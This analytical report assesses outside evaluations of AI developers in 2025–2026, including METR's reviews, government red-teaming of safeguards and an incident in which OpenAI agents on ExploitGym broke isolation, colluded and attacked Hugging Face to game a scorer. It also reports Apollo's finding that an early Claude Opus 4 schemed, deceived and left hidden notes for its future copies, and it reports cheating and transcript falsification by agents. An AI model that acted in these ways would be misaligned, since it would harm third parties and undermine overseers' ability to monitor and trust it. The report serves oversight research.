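Using figures in Anthropic's private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is below the threshold of 2. An acceleration of 1.97 would mean, for example, that models that used to gain 10 points a year on some index of ability now gain 19.7.

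Anthropic described AI's effect on its research speed more reassuringly in the public report than in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

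The public wording described the central estimate accurately but left out how close it was to the threshold of two. If the estimate were 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the true acceleration was above two. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and 1.85 was a better one, the chance would still be about 31%. The standard error is invented, but any realistic figure would be much larger than the 0.03 gap between the estimate and the threshold.

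Information is most useful when a decision is close, and this one was very close. But METR's review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. At the pace METR measured that month, time horizons would have roughly doubled in those 16 weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought from reading the acceleration study that Anthropic had now crossed the threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it cited its expectations for future models, not METR's calculation.

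### Do the reviews give Anthropic too much credibility?

A company can benefit when a respected outsider publishes a favourable verdict. If the company also controls what the outsider may publish, readers have reason to wonder what was left out. Brinsa makes this point about the November work, in which METR controlled its methods and conclusions but Anthropic controlled the evidence.

Anthropic's powers were considerable, though it rarely used them to alter the first four reviews:

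| Review | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What Anthropic had METR remove |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Veto and redaction | A detail about training, in one minor objection |
| May 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Redaction | Non-public information; METR described the omissions that mattered |

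METR also published many disagreements, including its finding in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic would presumably have blocked that review if it had wanted only praise. But in each of the sabotage reviews and both reviews of automated research, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk, so nobody knows what Anthropic would have done if METR had called a model dangerous.

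A veto is also less harmful than it might seem. Suppose 20 of 100 risk reports have seriously wrong conclusions. A reviewer rejects 16 of those 20 and endorses the other 84 reports, including four bad ones. If the companies veto all 16 rejections, readers see only the 84 endorsements, and about 5% of those are mistaken, the same rate as without a veto.

The veto does hide the 16 bad reports among the reports that nobody reviewed. METR had a partial remedy in March and May, because Anthropic allowed it to say publicly that a review was under way. If no review had then appeared, people could have asked why.

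Endorsements become less reliable if the reviewer goes easy on the company to keep its access. If the reviewer in the example endorsed half of the 16 reports it would otherwise have rejected, 12 of 92 endorsements would be mistaken, or 13%. Deception by the company could do more damage. If false information led the reviewer to catch only four of the 20 bad reports, 16 of 96 endorsements would be mistaken, or about 17%. Removing the veto would not solve either problem.

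When METR released the pilot review, it acknowledged this weakness, saying that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. It had tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models.

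Some evidence suggests that Anthropic was not gaming the reviews. It corrected its own statement about training pressure, told METR about the missing survey answer and disclosed problems with an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out hidden tasks unnoticed. A company determined to mislead METR could have kept quiet about all three. But a company has little to lose by being honest when everyone agrees that the risk is low, and would have more to lose if admitting a mistake might delay an important model.

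Greater access can make deception harder, because evaluators can look for evidence themselves instead of relying on answers to their questions. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues published their review five days after the announcement, but it followed the older terms because they had agreed to do it earlier.

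However, a company may want to redact more when an evaluator sees more. METR saw far more in its acceleration study than in the pilot review, but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa notes that METR thought the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

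That reliance makes METR's independence more important. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission for these reviews, and a company that dislikes a verdict can decline the next one. A second organisation with the same access could check METR's judgement without the evidence becoming public, but it would need staff with the same scarce skills.

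## Red-teaming and advice before a model is released

By the time METR finished its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, the public had been using the model for weeks. Outside evaluators are more likely to influence a developer if they reach it earlier. In 2025, government testers attacked safeguards at both OpenAI and Anthropic. That year, METR and two other reviewers also advised OpenAI before a release it couldn't undo, and Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. The companies fixed many problems in response, but neither announced that outside advice had led it to postpone a release.

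### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for two unreleased products, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack it again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released the products in July and August.

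The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports on the weaknesses it found. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products and to others by changing how it enforces its rules. It also retrained some of its classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two new weaknesses. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses harmless, but they then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

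Both government bodies also tested the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two bodies found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but one discovery led it to restructure the whole safeguard. During critical periods, the teams were in touch every day.

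| | UK institute at OpenAI | US centre at OpenAI | Both at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | May to August 2025 | July 2025 | About a year, to September 2025 |
| Weaknesses | More than a dozen reports | 2 | Number not published |
| Time to repair | Not published | Within one business day | Not published |
| Staff | Not published | Not published | Not published |

If the UK institute had four people working full-time at OpenAI for 12 weeks, it spent 48 staff-weeks, or just under four per report. This is a guess, and the true figure could easily be half or double that.

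OpenAI reports that its own staff and outsiders spent more than 5,000 hours (at least 125 staff-weeks) on other testing of its biological safeguards. Some of that work may have come after the institute's, but the institute's findings still suggest that a developer can test a safeguard extensively and miss many weaknesses.

OpenAI let the institute read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Without these advantages, a real attacker would have found some of the weaknesses much harder to discover. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. By then, anyone developing an attack that worked on many different requests would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they succeeded.

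Almost all of these details come from the two companies. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, wrote that the centre's work had led to concrete security improvements, but referred readers to the companies' posts for the specifics. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also referred readers to those posts. The four accounts agree, but they are not independent of each other, and the companies had little reason to publicise any weaknesses they had not fixed.

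The US centre attacked ChatGPT Agent only after its release, although it had studied the system earlier. The delay mattered less than it might have because OpenAI runs the product on its own servers and could fix it for all users at once.

### A release that OpenAI couldn't undo

OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. OpenAI acknowledges that once the weights are public, it can't add safeguards or withdraw access, even if someone retrains the model to cause harm.

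Before the release, OpenAI tried what such a person might do by retraining the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then tested whether the model reached "High", a capability threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its methods. These reviewers saw a draft paper with early results from a different model, received details of the training data and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers.

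METR (2025) made 17 recommendations to OpenAI and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days. METR hasn't published how much staff time the work took, but a review of this size probably took a few staff-weeks.

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations altogether. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers considered urgent. The table lists METR's six urgent recommendations, then the three urgent ones that OpenAI declined, which probably came from the other reviewers.

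| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Used a corrected version, reran the models and added a similar new test |
| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures containing deliberate mistakes |
| Show how scores change with more computing or more attempts | Added charts |
| State what money, skill and data an attacker would have | Clarified this in the paper |
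| Separate refusals to answer from inability to answer | Reported them separately |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" | Explained the role of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |
| Let the model make several attempts and keep the best, on every test | Declined: had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from the rest |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is "High" | Declined: ProtocolQA gave evidence that no other test did |
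| Estimate how much gpt-oss could help where closed models refuse to answer | Declined: closed models already answered nearly all of the test questions |

OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, presumably because it considered the one about criteria only partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11. OpenAI could not have followed all the advice it received, because one reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA and METR wanted to make it more reliable.

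ProtocolQA mattered because OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, had beaten experts on the company's other three biology tests. A model's classification could therefore depend on ProtocolQA alone, and an earlier version of it had overestimated models' scores. OpenAI added a test using 52 procedures that weren't available online, so models couldn't have memorised them. The retrained gpt-oss-120b scored below the expert benchmarks on both tests, and OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that it had not reached "High".

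OpenAI writes in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), its paper on the experiments, that the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The reviewers made those results more reliable, but nothing suggests that they changed the decision. Using the corrected ProtocolQA lowered models' scores, which by itself made a false alarm less likely. Training on similar material had the opposite purpose, since it gave the model a better chance of reaching the threshold.

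OpenAI also did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights, or what a group with more funding than OpenAI had assumed could do with them. When METR asked again about the criteria for "High", OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them.

Early advice is worth more when a release is irreversible. In the earlier example of a release decision, releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 and a delay causes a loss of 15. If the company runs the model on its own computers and can stop 80% of the harm after release, the loss from releasing a dangerous model falls to 20. Even after a warning from the stronger test, the expected loss from releasing is then about 9, less than the loss from a delay, so the company releases anyway and the test is worth nothing. If the company publishes the weights and can't limit the harm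 afterwards, the same test is worth 5.45.

The reviewers gave their advice before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI could still change the training data and add tests. If they had waited for the results, OpenAI would have had to repeat much of the work.

Although releasing gpt-oss was irreversible, withholding it would not have kept similar biology abilities from someone who could download other open models. While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which did about as well on many of the biology tests.

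### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research was much blunter and advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or inside the company. It gave this advice because the model often schemed and deceived when tested in invented situations where deceiving people would help it achieve a goal. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading malicious software, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic disclosed the advice in May 2025 in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety tests.

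Anthropic broadly confirmed Apollo's findings but thought them less alarming than they sounded. The situations called for extreme actions that might not have worked in reality. The early version was also too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, a fault Anthropic had already noticed and believed it had largely fixed by release. In Anthropic's own tests, the final version attempted sabotage about as often as the company's previously released models.

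Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had warned about, but this is weak evidence that the warning worked, because developers routinely keep training early versions and Anthropic already knew about a fault that partly explained Apollo's results. If there was a 90% chance that Anthropic would have made the same repairs anyway, Apollo deserves about a tenth of the credit for them. It may deserve more for showing how serious the fault could be, and for giving the public a warning to compare with Anthropic's response.

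The advice against internal use is harder to assess. Outsiders can see which version a company releases, but not which versions its employees use.

### METR's evaluations in 2026

METR published five pre-release evaluations between June and November 2026, one for OpenAI and four for Anthropic. They show how much an evaluator can learn with the time and access that companies now allow.

METR (2026) had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about risk. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

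| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. It based this conclusion on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

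This evaluation was unlikely to change the release. OpenAI could have postponed the release after a private warning, but METR would have needed good evidence to justify a warning, and its main measurement had failed. METR also could not count on being able to publish a warning, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it still advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

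METR (2026) had ten business days to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR did not check whether the model was aligned or had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

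Anthropic released the model on 22 September, the day METR published its summary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the outside testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

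That wording could give readers too much confidence. METR had not tried to verify the threshold, and a short test of a model's abilities is weak evidence of how fast research is moving across a company. Six weeks later, after studying Anthropic's internal data, METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In ten business days, METR might have noticed a dramatic jump in ability, and Anthropic could then have delayed the release. METR would probably have missed a less obvious problem. Anthropic would also have found it easier to set aside a worrying result because METR had not tied its results to a threshold at which Anthropic had promised to act.

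METR's other evaluations for Anthropic had similar limits. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee, and used its own tests only as a supplement.

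Anthropic had more time to respond to a bad result with Claude Mythos 5.2, because METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before publishing them. But by the time the summary appeared, METR was directing readers to its newer study, which drew on much more internal information.

If three people worked throughout each ten-day evaluation, it took six staff-weeks, and five evaluations of that size would take 30, compared with about 200 for the biology trial. Pre-release evaluations therefore take little enough staff time to be worthwhile even if they rarely affect a release. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does this work partly to try out arrangements between companies and outside evaluators. Trying them out is valuable if it leads to better access, but that benefit should shrink as the arrangements become routine.

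### Dangers that begin before release

METR had criticised the emphasis on pre-release testing well before it did these evaluations. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, compared such testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. Some of this could happen during training, before there is a finished model to test.

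METR therefore wanted companies to test models earlier, forecast the abilities of future ones, improve security and internal monitoring, and tell the public more about models they hadn't released.

The argument is convincing for dangers that come from a model's own behaviour. Suppose employees use a model for 12 weeks before its release, with the same risk each week. An evaluator who reports at the end of week 10 can help prevent at most a sixth of the total risk over those 12 weeks.

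METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports the same conclusion. The model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected this and told METR, since OpenAI would then probably notice worse behaviour too. A future model that seemed to misbehave much less might be safer, or it might be better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that evaluators can't tell which is true through a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. For misalignment, METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" than assessments of one model at its release. In 2026, METR also helped test companies' internal monitoring, and OpenAI widened its monitoring.

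The argument is weaker for misuse by the public. Unless someone steals a model, a would-be terrorist can't use it until the company releases it, so the weeks before release are a sensible time to test safeguards against biological misuse. Testing then is even more important when the company plans to publish the weights. METR accepted much of this in 2025, writing that pre-release testing could prevent many harms and was probably necessary, though not sufficient. It complained that other measures received too little attention.

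An evaluator should choose when to test based on the danger that concerns it. The last ten days before release are a poor time to test whether a model might sabotage its developer, but they could be enough to find a serious flaw in a safeguard.

### Would the developers have found the weaknesses themselves?

The companies cite their repairs as evidence that outside testing is valuable. A sceptic could reply that the faults were small and that developers would have found them eventually, because they have more staff and better access than any outsider.

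Some of the record supports the sceptic. Anthropic already knew about a fault behind Apollo's findings, several of OpenAI's changes to its gpt-oss work only clarified the paper, and the UK institute found some weaknesses with help that no attacker would have had. OpenAI adopted half of the recommendations on gpt-oss, compared with the 27% of tested changes that US cities adopted. Its rate was higher partly because it had asked for suggestions it could carry out quickly.

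The government tests are harder to dismiss. Anthropic gave the testers its documentation of known vulnerabilities so they could concentrate on finding new ones. One vulnerability they found was clearly more than a small fault, since it led Anthropic to restructure a safeguard. At OpenAI, the US team combined expertise in AI and conventional computer security, and it kept working on two weaknesses that had first looked harmless. OpenAI fixed them in a day, which shows that they were easy to repair, but not that they were easy to find or would have done little damage.

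The value of a repair depends largely on how much sooner outside evaluators make it happen. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that an attacker exploits a weakness and causes a loss of 100. Fixing it six months earlier avoids an expected loss of about 11, compared with 2 for fixing it one month earlier. Nobody has published the figures needed to estimate this for the weaknesses found in 2025. Companies could help by recording which outside findings were new to them and whether their own teams were already working on something similar.

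Anthropic also runs bug bounty programmes, which pay members of the public for reporting weaknesses. It finds that these programmes produce many varied reports, while specialist teams can use deep technical knowledge to uncover complex problems. An evaluator with few staff should therefore leave common faults to the bounty programmes and spend its time on weaknesses the company lacks the expertise to find.

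## Investigations from inside the companies

In an embedded investigation, outside staff work with a company's internal data and people. This can address questions about the whole company that testing one finished model can't settle, such as whether AI is speeding up the company's research. METR published three in 2026, not counting its red-teaming exercises. One covered four companies, one followed a hacking incident at OpenAI, and the last measured the pace of progress at Anthropic.

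### Four companies in one report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal model and read its written reasoning. They also gave METR confidential information about what their models could do, how fast the models were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report nine weeks later. If six people worked on it full-time for those 13 weeks, it took 78 staff-weeks, but that staffing level is only a guess.

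METR investigated whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, either to finish the task or to look as if they had. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

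METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment at the time, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. It expected this reassurance to weaken within months as models improved, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

METR had more freedom than under its earlier agreements because the companies had no right to approve the public report. But each company could redact or anonymise its own information, and METR flagged a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided obvious comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

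Each company could also withdraw without explanation at any time before it approved the use of its information. This could distort a report about a whole industry. Suppose five companies take part, and the one with the weakest monitoring leaves after reading METR's private draft. The public report then covers only the four with better monitoring, and readers can't tell that a fifth took part.

METR acknowledged that it offered this option partly to protect its relationships with the companies. One reader commented that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably right while access is voluntary, so METR had to give up some accountability to get four competitors into the same study.

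METR's progress report for those months doesn't name any decision that a company changed because of the study. Each company received a private report, so some may have made changes that outsiders can't see.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

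METR could not have planned for this investigation. On 28 July, it published a post on how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to investigate this one. Its staff arrived that evening. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research.

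OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident.

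METR's post had set out the access that investigators would need, which The Decoder summarised. OpenAI provided much of it:

| Access METR recommended | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
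| Automated searches of training data | Not part of the inquiry, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, a fault that affects an estimated 30% to 40% of the software targets in ExploitGym. These agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes raised ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. The agents had also falsified small entries in about 7% of the transcripts as experiments.

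The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, or about 3.6 staff-weeks. They also wrote and revised the report elsewhere. If all three worked full-time from the agreement until publication on 26 August, the total was 12 staff-weeks.

They could work this quickly because AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). If the average was two million, reading them all at an ordinary speed would take more than 3,000 staff-weeks. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

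This saved a lot of staff time but made the findings less reliable. The AI analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and they often accepted the attacking agents' own view of events. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack it was helping to analyze. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

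The later visits improved the evidence considerably. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out what this search might miss, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, and they revised and expanded their report. The original agreement covered only two days, so a company that wanted to limit the inquiry could have stopped after the first visit.

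OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction.

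Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the incident. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. METR's inquiry had not covered OpenAI's response, so Hawley probably based this criticism mainly on other evidence.

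At a hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and how to anticipate future incidents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Hawley also argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The day before the hearing, a legal group had sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission.

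METR gave the senators an account from people who had examined the evidence and did not work for OpenAI. But OpenAI and Hugging Face had already described the attack publicly, and a hack by hundreds of AI agents would probably have led to a hearing anyway. METR deserves more credit for what the senators could learn than for their decision to hold the hearing.

The inquiry used few staff-weeks, but it needed three experienced people at almost no notice. Four such incidents a year, at 12 staff-weeks each, would take 48 staff-weeks, or about one person's working year. But one spare researcher could not do that work, because each incident would need three people in the same month. An evaluator that commits all its senior staff to planned projects has to interrupt a project whenever an incident occurs.

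### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's study of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 staff-weeks, a seventh of what the biology trial took. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI inside the company.

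METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, as Brinsa notes, but it did see their benchmark scores, which affected the result. Mowshowitz explains that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Claude Mythos and was otherwise improving at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores made that hard to believe.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch's index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and predicts the model's score as:

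Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* controls how sharply scores rise with ability. If *a* is 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% on one a unit easier and 95% on one three units easier. A statistical procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that took different tests, if enough of the tests overlap.

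METR divided the rate at which these abilities had grown since October 2025 by the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent growth compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is wider mainly because the index has no natural unit, so the result depends on what METR assumes about the spread of task difficulty. Suppose the best model's ability rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next, so the second gain is 1.9 times the first. If a different assumption shrinks the top of the scale by 40%, the second gain becomes 11.4 and the acceleration almost disappears. If it stretches the top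 by half, the second gain becomes 28.5, nearly three times the first. Most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

METR's figure was lower when it included all developers, and METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration isn't real. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look faster than it was.

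Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement partly on evidence that METR couldn't publish. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit that news reports can easily leave out. AP (2026), for example, opened its report by saying that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

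### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they tried far more of them. AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

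In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That could be consistent with a mere doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that models improve through both training compute and better algorithms, and that finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, and experiments and researchers matter equally in finding them, then:

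Overall acceleration = 0.5 + 0.5 × √L

L is how many times faster AI makes researchers work. For progress to double, L has to be 9. Cotra estimates that the required L was between 4 and 9 when the acceleration began and is perhaps 10 now, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The same formula helps show what METR gained by going inside. In July, METR (2026) had estimated from outside the company how much coding agents sped up Anthropic's researchers. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produced eight times as much code, a standard economic model implied that they were 2.8 times as fast. Putting 2.8 into the formula gives an overall acceleration of only about 1.3. A forecaster who relied on the July estimate could have expected much slower progress than METR later found, although AI may have improved between July and October, and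 the estimate left out any help with work other than coding.

METR found a larger acceleration than some experts had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because AI companies had been saying for some time that their research was accelerating. Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 from the same index, close to METR's 1.9. Much of what the study added was therefore METR's judgement that the acceleration was real and mostly due to AI, and readers can't fully check that judgement.

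### Anthropic's announcement five days later

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, under the version in force since July, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

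METR's figure of 1.9 does not show whether Anthropic had reached that point, because METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year on average but 12 in their best sustained period, a current gain of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best.

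In early November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its study on 5 November. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The evidence for crediting METR is weak, despite the suggestive timing. Anthropic had already warned investors that the announcement might be close, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to keep such statements up to date. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the company probably learned little from the main finding.

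METR could still have had some influence. Its staff had questioned Anthropic's researchers for eleven weeks, and Anthropic had to read the study before publication to redact it. METR's work may have contributed even to the earlier warning to investors. Once the study was public, Anthropic would also have found it awkward to keep describing the threshold as still in the future. It seems reasonable to give METR between a tenth and a third of the credit for the timing, and less for the announcement itself.

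The study had a clearer effect on people outside Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues brought forward their forecast for automated AI research partly because of it, and Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlighted METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A legislator or a rival company could act on that finding, but none had by mid-November.

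### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

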